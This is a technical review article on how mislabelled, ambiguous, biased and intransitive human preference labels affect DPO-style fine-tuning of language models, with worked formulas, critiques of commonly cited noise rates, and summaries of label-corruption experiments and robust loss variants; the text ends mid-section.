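# Robustness of preference-based fine-tuning to noisy and contradictory human labels

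## Preference fine-tuning and the ways a label can be wrong

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen answer and less likely to produce answers like the rejected one. Developers use this method near the end of training, after the model has learnt from a large body of text and from worked examples, mainly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

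Preference fine-tuning treats every label as correct. Many labels aren't, or aren't correct in any simple sense, because annotators misclick, misread, guess when two answers are about equally good, and want different things from a chatbot. A model is robust to this if bad labels do little damage to its behaviour. Most proposed remedies change how much each comparison counts during training, and they all have difficulty with labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. Such a label may be a mistake that should count for little, or it may be a correct judgement about something the model has yet to learn. Discounting the correct ones throws away some of the most useful data.

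### From a comparison to a training signal

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe the usual way of collecting these pairs. A model that has had some fine-tuning generates two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Many teams reuse public datasets instead. Two of these appear often in work on noisy labels. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with competing summaries, and Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) contains nearly 170,000 dialogues.

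Labellers are asked to compare responses rather than give them marks out of ten partly because comparing seems to be easier. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites experiments in which people found it easier than giving absolute ratings. But a bare comparison doesn't show how much better the winner was, or how sure the labeller felt.

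To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward score r and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Under this model, some labels will therefore favor the lower-scored response, and this will happen more often when the scores are close.

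Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older training route, has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the dataset, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the labelled winner and loser. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, while a penalty of strength β keeps it near the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that fine-tuning starts from. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), which proposes a different objective, describes RLHF as often slow, because the model has to keep generating text during training, and as quite unstable.

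Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the model that best satisfies the penalised RLHF objective gives each response the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

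What remains is the implicit reward, the log of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it, scaled by β. The margin m is the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser:

m = β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

A negative margin m means the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with m in place of the difference in scores.

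Each training update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The gradient weight scales each example's contribution to the update. Differentiating the loss with respect to m gives a weight of σ(−m), apart from the constant factor β.

| Margin m | Probability the model gives to the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (ranks the pair against its label) | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
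| 0 (cannot rank the pair) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +4 (ranks the pair as labelled) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair with a margin of −4 gets about 55 times as much weight as a pair with a margin of +4. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.50. The margins spread out during training, and a pair's margin falls to −4 when what the model learns from other pairs pushes it away from that pair's label.

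DPO's weighting is sensible if the labels are right, since a model gains little from training on pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a simplified version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. But they only compared DPO's weight with no weight at all, so their test doesn't show whether the weight has to stay high for pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that it shouldn't, because when a label is wrong, the weight is largest where the model has the best grounds for disagreeing, and this amplifies the error.

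This effect can be strong. Suppose one label in five is reversed, and the model has learned to put every pair in its true order by a margin of 4. Measured against the given labels, correctly labelled pairs then have a margin of +4 and reversed pairs have a margin of −4. The reversed pairs now carry 93% of the total gradient weight, up from 20% at the start of training, when every pair had a weight of 0.50. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper about weighting individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), reaches a similar conclusion through formal analysis. It finds that, when labels are flipped uniformly at random, reducing the weight of suspect pairs early in training removes more good signal than noise, and that the reduction helps only later, once flipped labels dominate the gradient.

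### Three kinds of difficult pair

The calculation above assumed that every pair at −4 was mislabelled. Real datasets also contain correctly labelled pairs at −4, and pairs that should never reach a large margin. Three invented examples illustrate the difference.

A mislabelled example is a pair of responses whose label is wrong. For instance, an annotator working quickly might click on the response that says a leap year has 365 days instead of the one that says 366. A competent model will correctly rank the 366 response higher, contradicting the label.

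An example is ambiguous when neither response is clearly better. Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a grey cat, the responses offer "Ash" and "Pebble", and the annotator picks "Ash". Neither choice would be an error, so the ideal margin m is near 0. However, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows, so a model with enough capacity that repeatedly sees this pair with the same label can keep lowering its loss by memorising a strong preference for "Ash".

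A hard-but-correct example has a correct label that the model struggles to learn. For example, suppose a prompt asks for the original price of a shirt that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The preferred response gives the correct answer, £100. The rejected response adds 20% of £80 to the sale price and gets £96, with each step neatly laid out. A weak model may well favour the rejected response, because correct answers usually come with similar working.

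If the leap-year pair and the shirt pair both have a margin of −4, DPO gives each a weight of 0.98, and a rule that reduces the weight at −4 reduces it for both. The margin alone cannot separate them, so any method that does must also use a second judge, a trusted set of clean labels, the pair's history during training, or an assumption about how errors arise.

### How labels come to be wrong

The simplest assumption is that labels are reversed at random, each with the same small probability, whatever the pair contains. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call such data ε-mislabelled, where ε is the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one (other papers write η). Liang and colleagues show that if people would prefer a response with probability P, the best DPO solution on flipped data gives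 it probability P + (1 − 2P)η. With P at 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, that probability is 0.74. Random flips therefore weaken a preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. This holds for the ideal solution, where errors on similar pairs average out, but a large network that memorises individual labels doesn't reach that solution.

Annotators rarely make slips at a uniform rate; they make more when the two responses are close in quality. Im and Li treat this case separately, as uncertain data, and Zhu and colleagues write the flip probability as 1 − σ(α(r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are here the true rewards of the better and the worse response and α sets how sharply the annotator distinguishes them. With α at 1, a reward gap of 0.2 gives a 45% chance of a reversed label, and a gap of 3 gives 5%. These errors are therefore concentrated on pairs where a reversal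 does the least harm, because the worse response is nearly as good. At α = 1 the formula is also the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels follow the distribution that the DPO loss assumes. Zhu and colleagues find that their reweighting offers no benefit in this case.

This can produce a lot of apparent noise. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the noise-free order even though no simulated annotator had misread anything.

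Systematic bias is worse because it pushes labels in one direction. If an annotator consistently rewards length, collecting more labels only reinforces the pattern. AI judges can be biased too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) padded 23 list-style answers with reworded copies of their own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The paper also swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, and GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. These results are for 2023 models and are now out of date, but researchers still test for such biases. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a setting that flips labels according to response length, so that the data favor shorter responses.

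Bias also makes a negative margin a less reliable sign of a bad label. If a bias is consistent enough, the model learns it, and the margins for the biased labels rise towards +4. The pairs at −4 can then be the ones where an annotator judged on substance instead of following the bias, so reducing their weight would entrench the bias.

When labels contradict each other, it may be that none of them is wrong. One annotator may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, so they label the same pair differently, each reporting their own preference accurately. If 60% of annotators favour the short answer, a Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of about 0.4 in its favour, a mild preference that perhaps no individual holds. Liang and colleagues attribute unavoidable noise to the "inherent cognitive bias among different annotators", which treats differences of taste as error. Methods that model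 individual annotators do not make that assumption.

Scores cannot represent intransitive preferences. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. To reproduce this cycle, r_A would have to be greater than itself. If the three labels are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so every margin stays at 0 and the model learns nothing from the labels, even though they are sincere. This can happen even when each annotator is consistent. If three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Rafailov and colleagues mention the von Neumann winner, an alternative from the theory of learning by comparison that needs no underlying score. It is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other.

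### How many labels are noisy?

Papers in this field often open with the claim that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, but this figure is much less certain than it sounds. It matters because several methods take an assumed error rate as input, and because a rate that high makes drastic treatment of suspicious pairs seem reasonable.

One main source for the range is Gao and colleagues, who state it in their abstract and support it with a table of rates from earlier work. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. Most of the table's entries don't concern human labellers. For AI labellers, the rates include 15 to 34% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots, and 22% on TL;DR. For reward models, they range from about 21% on TL;DR to nearly 37% on a safety dataset from Meta. These rates measure how well machines stand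 in for people, not how often people err.

The entry for human labellers is 19 to 37%, again on MT-Bench, and Gao and colleagues describe it as the share of noisy preferences from crowd workers. But in the original study, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they considered experts and more skilled than the average crowd worker. On first-turn questions, two of these people agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as well. The 19% and 37% match the corresponding rates of disagreement.

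The range measures how often two experts disagreed, and neither expert's label was the ground truth. The upper end is especially misleading as a flip rate because it includes cases where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner, although neither label reverses the other. Chance agreement is also lower with three options (33%) than with two (50%).

Even the 19% disagreement rate overstates the error rate if each comparison has a correct answer. When two annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, only one of them is wrong. If each errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 81% agreement implies that e is about 11%. This estimate can be too low if annotators share a bias, such as a weakness for long answers, because they will sometimes agree when both are wrong.

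When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues also showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about a third of the disagreements were slips or close calls, and that in many of the others labellers saw the case for GPT-4's choice but kept their own. However, some of the labellers who were willing to change may have been deferring to a fluent explanation.

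The other source, the first version of *ROPO*, compared human annotators, the dataset's existing labels and two language models, using 200 pairs for the humans and 1,000 for the models. Agreement ranged from 57 to 76%, which the researchers interpreted as 25 to 45% noise. The same objections apply, and allowing for errors by both judges in each comparison would lower the noise estimate to roughly 14 to 31%.

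The 20 to 40% figure originally recorded disagreement between people and machines, but later work came to cite it as a rate of labeling errors. A later version of *ROPO* reports that many studies have observed 20 to 40% noise with both human and AI annotators, and it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues then cite *ROPO* for the statement that 20 to 40% of annotations in commonly used datasets "contain labeling errors".

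Other recent estimates vary. Im and Li relay a concern from two earlier papers that HH contains more than 25% noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 5 to 20% flipped labels for most real annotation, a range that includes the 11% above. Estimates differ partly because studies check labels against different standards. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to score the chosen and rejected responses in public DPO datasets, treating one model's judgment as the truth. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a stricter test to build a clean comparison set, reversing a label only if three different language models all reject it. This test will catch fewer errors but reverse fewer correct labels, and it still can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual preference that none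 of the three models shares.

*PORT* reports a small check on 128 pairs from HH, split in half by how clearly a small language model separated the two responses before any preference training. A reward model agreed with the dataset's label on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs and 59.4% of the others. The overall disagreement of 29% is within the familiar range, but 26 of the 37 disputed pairs are in the less clearly separated half. The sample is tiny and the reward model can be wrong, but MT-Bench found the same pattern on more data. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. A single flip rate of 0.3 for a whole dataset would therefore be too high for its clear pairs and too low for its close ones.

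## What happened when researchers corrupted labels on purpose

Real preference datasets have no verified set of correct labels, so researchers can't count the wrong ones exactly or know what a model would have learned without them. Instead, they start with labels they treat as correct and reverse a known share of them. Gao and colleagues, the source of the disputed noise rates above, ran such an experiment in 2024, and later work on noisy preferences often cites it. The models were small by current standards, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

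### The experiment

For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and giving helpful replies in dialogues (part of HH), the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the human labels and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. They tested T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that had already been trained on worked examples. It wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled the pairs with a chosen error rate, from 5 to 50%, and the researchers then used DPO to train the model on the labelled pairs.

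The win rate here is the share of held-out prompts on which the 11B reward model scored the trained model's response above one from the same model before DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on this measure. The noise rates are well defined because the 11B model's preferences are treated as the correct labels. But the same model also scores the results, so the experiment only measures how well DPO recovers that model's preferences, which were themselves learned from human labels containing errors.

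Gao and colleagues built three simulated annotators, which differ in the pairs they get wrong:

- The random annotator reverses each correct label with the same fixed probability, whatever the pair contains.
- The stochastic annotator picks the better response with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/T). This is the earlier formula for errors on close pairs, with 1/T in place of α, so a higher temperature T makes its choices less predictable.
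- The Gaussian annotator adds an error drawn from a bell curve to each reward and picks whichever response then scores higher. It imitates a reward model that approximates human preferences imperfectly.

At a temperature of 0.9, 20% of the labels on TL;DR were wrong, and the errors were concentrated on close pairs. The random annotator at 20% instead mislabels close and clear pairs at the same rate. At a temperature of 1, where the labels fit DPO's assumptions, the fitted settings imply an error rate of just over 20% on TL;DR and nearly 30% on the dialogues.

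### Flat at first, then steep

Win rate always fell as label noise rose, and it fell faster at high noise levels. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm at 50%, where the labels are random. The harm makes sense because random labels still push a model away from its starting point, in directions unrelated to quality.

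Simple counting explains much of this shape. At flip rate ε, each reversed label cancels a correct one, leaving a net signal from only a fraction 1 − 2ε of the labels. Random variation between examples doesn't shrink with that signal, so as a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Correct minus reversed labels, per 100 | Labels needed to match 100 clean ones |
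|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 80 | about 160 |
| 20% | 60 | about 280 |
| 30% | 40 | about 625 |
| 40% | 20 | about 2,500 |
| 45% | 10 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Going from 10 to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40 to 50% removes all of it.

The most quoted result from this experiment is that a ten-point increase in label noise can lower win rate by 30 points. This figure appears in the original abstract, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *When Human Preferences Flip* without saying that it is the worst case, from the steep end of the curve. On these tasks, a team that reduces label noise from 20% to 10% should expect win rate to rise by less than ten points.

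Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters, not the type. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two of the three types are nearly the same. The logistic curve behind the stochastic annotator and the bell curve behind the Gaussian one have very similar shapes. To produce the same error rate, anywhere from 5 to 45%, the Gaussian annotator's spread has to be about 1.6 to 1.8 times the stochastic annotator's temperature. In effect, the experiment compares errors spread evenly with errors concentrated on close pairs. None of the annotators has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, so the result doesn't extend to labels that are wrong in the same direction.

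### The remedies they tried

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to stop the model from fitting its data so closely. They raised β, which holds the model nearer to the reference model, and separately raised the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random on each step. Raising β generally did not help and sometimes hurt performance, as with random and stochastic noise on TL;DR. Raising dropout clearly hurt performance. A likely reason for these results is that neither setting distinguishes correct labels from wrong ones. A pair at a margin of −4 gets a gradient weight of 0.98, apart from the constant factor β, whether its label is right or wrong.

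Filtering the pairs by confidence worked better. The researchers gave each pair a confidence score, c = σ(r*(y_w) − r*(y_l)), where r* is the true reward, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks at all noise rates for the stochastic and Gaussian annotators, even though it discarded more than half the data. Filtering had no effect against random flips. A threshold of 0.99 hurt performance in every condition because too little data remained.

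The printed formula is inconsistent with the reported results if y_w means the labelled winner, as it normally does in a DPO dataset. A reversed pair would then have a negative reward gap and a confidence below 0.5, so any threshold of 0.5 or more would remove every reversed label and eliminate the random noise. But the researchers report that the share of random errors stayed the same at every threshold. They also state that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, which requires that no pair scores below 0.5.

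Both statements make sense if y_w means the truly better response, as it does in the definition of the random annotator. The filter then measures how far apart two responses are and ignores which one the label favours. The paper never states this explicitly, but it is hard to find another reading that fits the results.

On this reading, a threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a true reward gap above 1.39. Random errors are as common among those pairs as among the rest, so filtering can't lower their rate. For the stochastic annotator at a temperature of 0.9, each remaining pair has at most an 18% chance of a reversed label, and most have a much lower chance. The experiment therefore shows the value of dropping pairs with small reward gaps when the judge has access to the true gap. It doesn't test the more obvious idea of dropping labels that the judge rates as wrong.

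This filter also doesn't account for how difficult a pair is for the model being trained. Pairs that pass the filter keep DPO's usual weights of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 at margins of −4, 0 and +4, while the rest get zero at all three. The shirt-price example from earlier and the mislabelled leap-year example would both keep their full weight as long as the judge rated the right and wrong answers far apart.

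Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested filters that use the label. They compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets without adding any noise, mainly by training Llama3-8B with DPO. One method scores each pair by how much the labelled winner's reward exceeds the loser's, then removes the lowest-scoring 10 to 40%. They report that removing 20 to 30% worked best, which they note matches the known noise in the HH dataset.

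Their results are less consistent than that. By the average score from a separate reward model, the best filtering rate was 30% on HH, 20% on a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and 40% on HelpSteer2, where the gain over no filtering was tiny. On UltraFeedback, every amount of filtering lowered the score. Their other measure, the share of responses that win or tie against the model trained on unfiltered data, was mostly above one half, but because it counts ties as successes, a result above one half doesn't necessarily mean that filtering helped.

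Yeh and Li got a stronger result by removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the rankings of more than half of six reward models. The average score rose on all four datasets, including from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Reversing the labels of those pairs instead lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.2. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2, they found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and some had correct labels. Because a disputed label often isn't a reversed one, there is good reason to remove these pairs rather than reverse their labels.

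### A theory of when noise does little harm

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li derive a flat-then-steep curve mathematically. They bound the population risk R, the probability that a trained model ranks a new pair in the wrong order.

The proof assumes a simplified setting in which each prompt is a vector of d numbers, the model's internal representation of it, and prompts fall into two clusters. The correct response is one token for every prompt in the first cluster and a different token for every prompt in the second. The vectors scatter around each cluster's centre according to the von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, and a parameter γ measures how tightly they bunch. The proof also requires the two centres to be far enough apart and training to stop early, while the loss is within a constant factor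 of its initial value.

Under these conditions, with N training pairs and a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, Im and Li show that

R ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for every flip rate ε up to

1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

Here c is a constant, and the O notation hides another. The flip rate ε doesn't appear in the first expression, so the guaranteed error is the same at every flip rate up to a limit somewhat below one half. Beyond that limit, the guarantee no longer holds. More data and tighter clusters move the limit closer to one half. If the hidden constant were 1, which the theorem doesn't establish, the guarantee would hold for clusters with γ = 1 up to about 25% flipped labels with 1,000 pairs and about 47% with 100,000.

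They also prove that the expected risk is exactly one half at ε = 1/2 and that the curve has zero curvature there, so the last part of the decline is close to a straight line. Staying robust when the clusters are loose or less separated requires the number of pairs to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, which contains the same factor as the rule of thumb above.

The assumptions are strong. Im and Li support them by showing that the representations in Llama-3.1-8B have almost equal lengths and point in similar directions, which is consistent with the assumed distribution but far from enough to establish it. Real responses also contain many tokens. Early stopping is probably the most important restriction, because it leaves out the later phase of training, when reversed pairs come to dominate the gradient and a large network can memorise them.

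The researchers' experiments followed the predicted pattern. They first trained a linear model on simulated 512-dimensional points, and its accuracy held up better under noise when the clusters were tighter or the samples larger. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's collections of statements that express particular attitudes. Accuracy held up under much more noise on a collection about willingness to make "acausal trades" (an idea from decision theory), which has well-separated representations, than on a less separated collection about removing safety precautions. Two variants of DPO that replace the logistic loss with a squared or a hinge loss behaved similarly.

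Robustness also varied by model, with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B the most robust and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the least. Ranking the three models by separation gave the same order. With so few models, though, separation could just be a proxy for general ability.

### Which findings carried over to newer models

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback after flipping labels at random, and GPT-4o-mini compared the model's responses with reference responses. On HH, plain DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% with no added noise to 81.8% with 20% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 30% and 79.6% with 40%. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% with no added noise to 55.5% with 40% flipped.

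So the flat part of the curve appears in this test too, and looks even flatter. But if 11% of the original labels were already wrong, as the MT-Bench figures suggested for expert labellers, the test covered error rates of 11 to 42% rather than 0 to 40%, and stopped before the steepest part of the curve. The main results also omit the model's win rate before DPO. If that was 78% on HH, flipping 40% of the labels removed three-quarters of the benefit of training; if it was 60%, flipping them removed a fifth.

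Nishimori and colleagues ran a second test, and its results had no flat part. They trained a small image network to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, using the same logistic loss as DPO. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% with no added noise to 80.8% with 10% of labels flipped, then to 73.9%, 66.2% and 58.3% as the rate rose to 40%. The image network went through its data a hundred times, whereas the language model saw its data once during preference training. The difference is probably because the image network memorised the wrong labels, but the researchers didn't vary the number of passes to check.

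Other groups report that DPO is quite sensitive to random flips. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama2-7B became much worse at ranking pairs as the flip rate rose from 10 to 40%. Two safety papers, *CompassDPO* (2026) and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), report marked declines at similar flip rates. All of these papers, including the one by Nishimori and colleagues, propose their own method and try to show that it beats plain DPO. They also use different tasks and measures, so their results don't give a single curve of performance against flip rate for current models.

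The measured effect of corrupted labels can depend heavily on the metric. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH with up to half the labels swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses had halved by the time about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

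Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, even though the corrupted model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Those scores weren't random, because their correlation with response length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the clean model.

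The effect of label noise depends on which labels are wrong, not only on how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or those with the smallest (the close pairs). Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, swapping the close pairs flipped 40% of preferences, compared with 23% for the clear pairs.

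This doesn't contradict the 2024 measurements, because the stochastic annotator is right at least half the time even on the closest pairs, so its errors can average out. Wu reversed every close pair, leaving no correct labels among them to offset the errors. The mild effect of reversing the clear pairs is harder to explain. Wu suggests that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal, and a pair with a margin of +4 does get a gradient weight of only 0.02, but reversing its label changes the margin to −4, where the weight is 0.98.

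## Correcting the loss for an assumed error rate

Developers often can't tell which labels are wrong, but they may have some idea of how many are. If the errors are random, knowing the error rate is enough to correct the training loss on average. Conservative DPO and robust DPO both assume a single rate for the whole dataset, while FA-DPO estimates a separate one for each pair. IPO, which researchers often test alongside them, limits how far one label can move the model and needs no error rate. Below, η is the true error rate and ε is the rate the loss assumes.

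### What random flips do to the ideal solution

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and 20% of labels flip at random. The formula from Liang and colleagues, P + (1 − 2P)η, gives 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68. With unlimited data, DPO therefore learns a 68% preference for A instead of 80%. It still ranks A first, but the margin shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the ranking survives. If P′ is the preference in the flipped data, then

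P′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(P − ½)

For any η below one half, P′ is on the same side of one half as P.

The shrinkage is worst for clear preferences. At η = 0.2, a 99% preference becomes 79%, and its ideal margin falls from 4.6 to 1.35. No pair can have an ideal margin above log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Smaller margins also keep the model nearer the reference model, much as a larger β would. For the 80% pair, the flips have the same effect as multiplying β by 1.84 and training on clean labels. Lowering β would undo this for one pair but not for all, because the factor by which the margin shrinks depends on the strength of the preference.

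### Why one label per pair is a problem

This calculation assumes many labels for each pair, but a typical preference dataset has only one. The recorded preference for A is then either 0% or 100%, whatever the true figure. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes DPO prone to overfitting. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward gap gives a 100% preference, so the best DPO solution for such a pair gives the rejected response a probability of zero at every value of β. The penalty meant to keep the model near the reference model therefore has no effect on where training would eventually end.

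In the example above, a single label favours B 32% of the time, so DPO would often train the model to eliminate the better response. Collecting a few more labels only partly solves the problem. Three independent labels for this pair would all agree 35% of the time with the flips and 52% without them, and the recorded preference would then still be 0% or 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses, no prompts and one label for each pair. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried. They did not train a language model. A language model uses the same parameters for similar pairs, so the labels on those pairs can counteract a bad label, and training usually stops long before margins become extreme. Still, the argument helps explain why raising β generally failed to protect the model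 in Gao and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

### Three changes to the loss

The DPO loss on the recorded label is L(m) = −log σ(m). The loss on the reversed label is L(−m), which equals L(m) + m.

**Conservative DPO** mixes the two losses. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators. The loss is

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

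and its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε. The extra term is a charge on large margins. At ε = 0.2 the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39 and is negative beyond it, so training pulls larger margins back. A pair with one label now has a finite target.

**Robust DPO**, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

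The subtraction cancels the effect of flipped labels on average. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaged over these two cases, the L(−m) terms cancel, and the coefficients of L(m) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which is 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly the loss that clean labels would have given. The gradient weight of the corrected loss is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

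**IPO** (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the notation used here, it minimises (m − ½)², up to a constant factor, so the target margin is ½ for every recorded winner. Because the margin includes β, a larger β now keeps the model closer to the reference model. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one is always preferred, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO's solution gives it 100% at both. For pairs with repeated labels, random flips multiply every ideal IPO margin by the same factor, 1 − 2η.

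| Margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | IPO, 1 − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1 |
| +4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −7 |

The IPO column is on a different scale, so only the ratios within it are comparable with the others.

Conservative and robust DPO shift every DPO weight by a constant. Both still give a disputed pair more weight than an undecided one, and conservative DPO raises the ratio between the two weights from about 2 to 2.6. IPO gives disputed pairs the most extra weight, because its weight grows without limit as the margin falls. All three methods therefore still give a large weight to the shirt-price example from earlier, and an equally large one to the mislabelled leap-year pair.

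Robust DPO works by giving more weight to pairs that the model already ranks as labeled. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have reversed labels, and the model ranks every pair in its true order by a margin of 4. Under plain DPO, the 80 correct labels push the true margins up with a total weight of 1.4, while the 20 reversed labels push them down with a total weight of 19.6. Under robust DPO, the totals are 28.1 up and 26.3 down. The net upward weight of 1.8 is the same as plain DPO would give with 100 correct labels. Under conservative DPO, both groups push the true margins down, because 4 is already above its target margin.

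This cancellation needs the correct and reversed labels to act on the same parts of the model. If a network memorises pairs one by one, nothing offsets a reversed label. Robust DPO also worsens the unbounded growth of the margin, because its weight at ε = 0.2 never falls below 0.33. Its loss has no lower bound, falling from −1.3 at a margin of 4 to −13.3 at a margin of 40. The loss on a single pair is also noisy. At a true margin of 4, it is −1.3 if the label is correct and 5.4 if the label is reversed, with an expected value of 0.02.

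### The guarantee and the experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with n training pairs and d model parameters, the gap in expected reward between robust DPO's solution and the best possible one is of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

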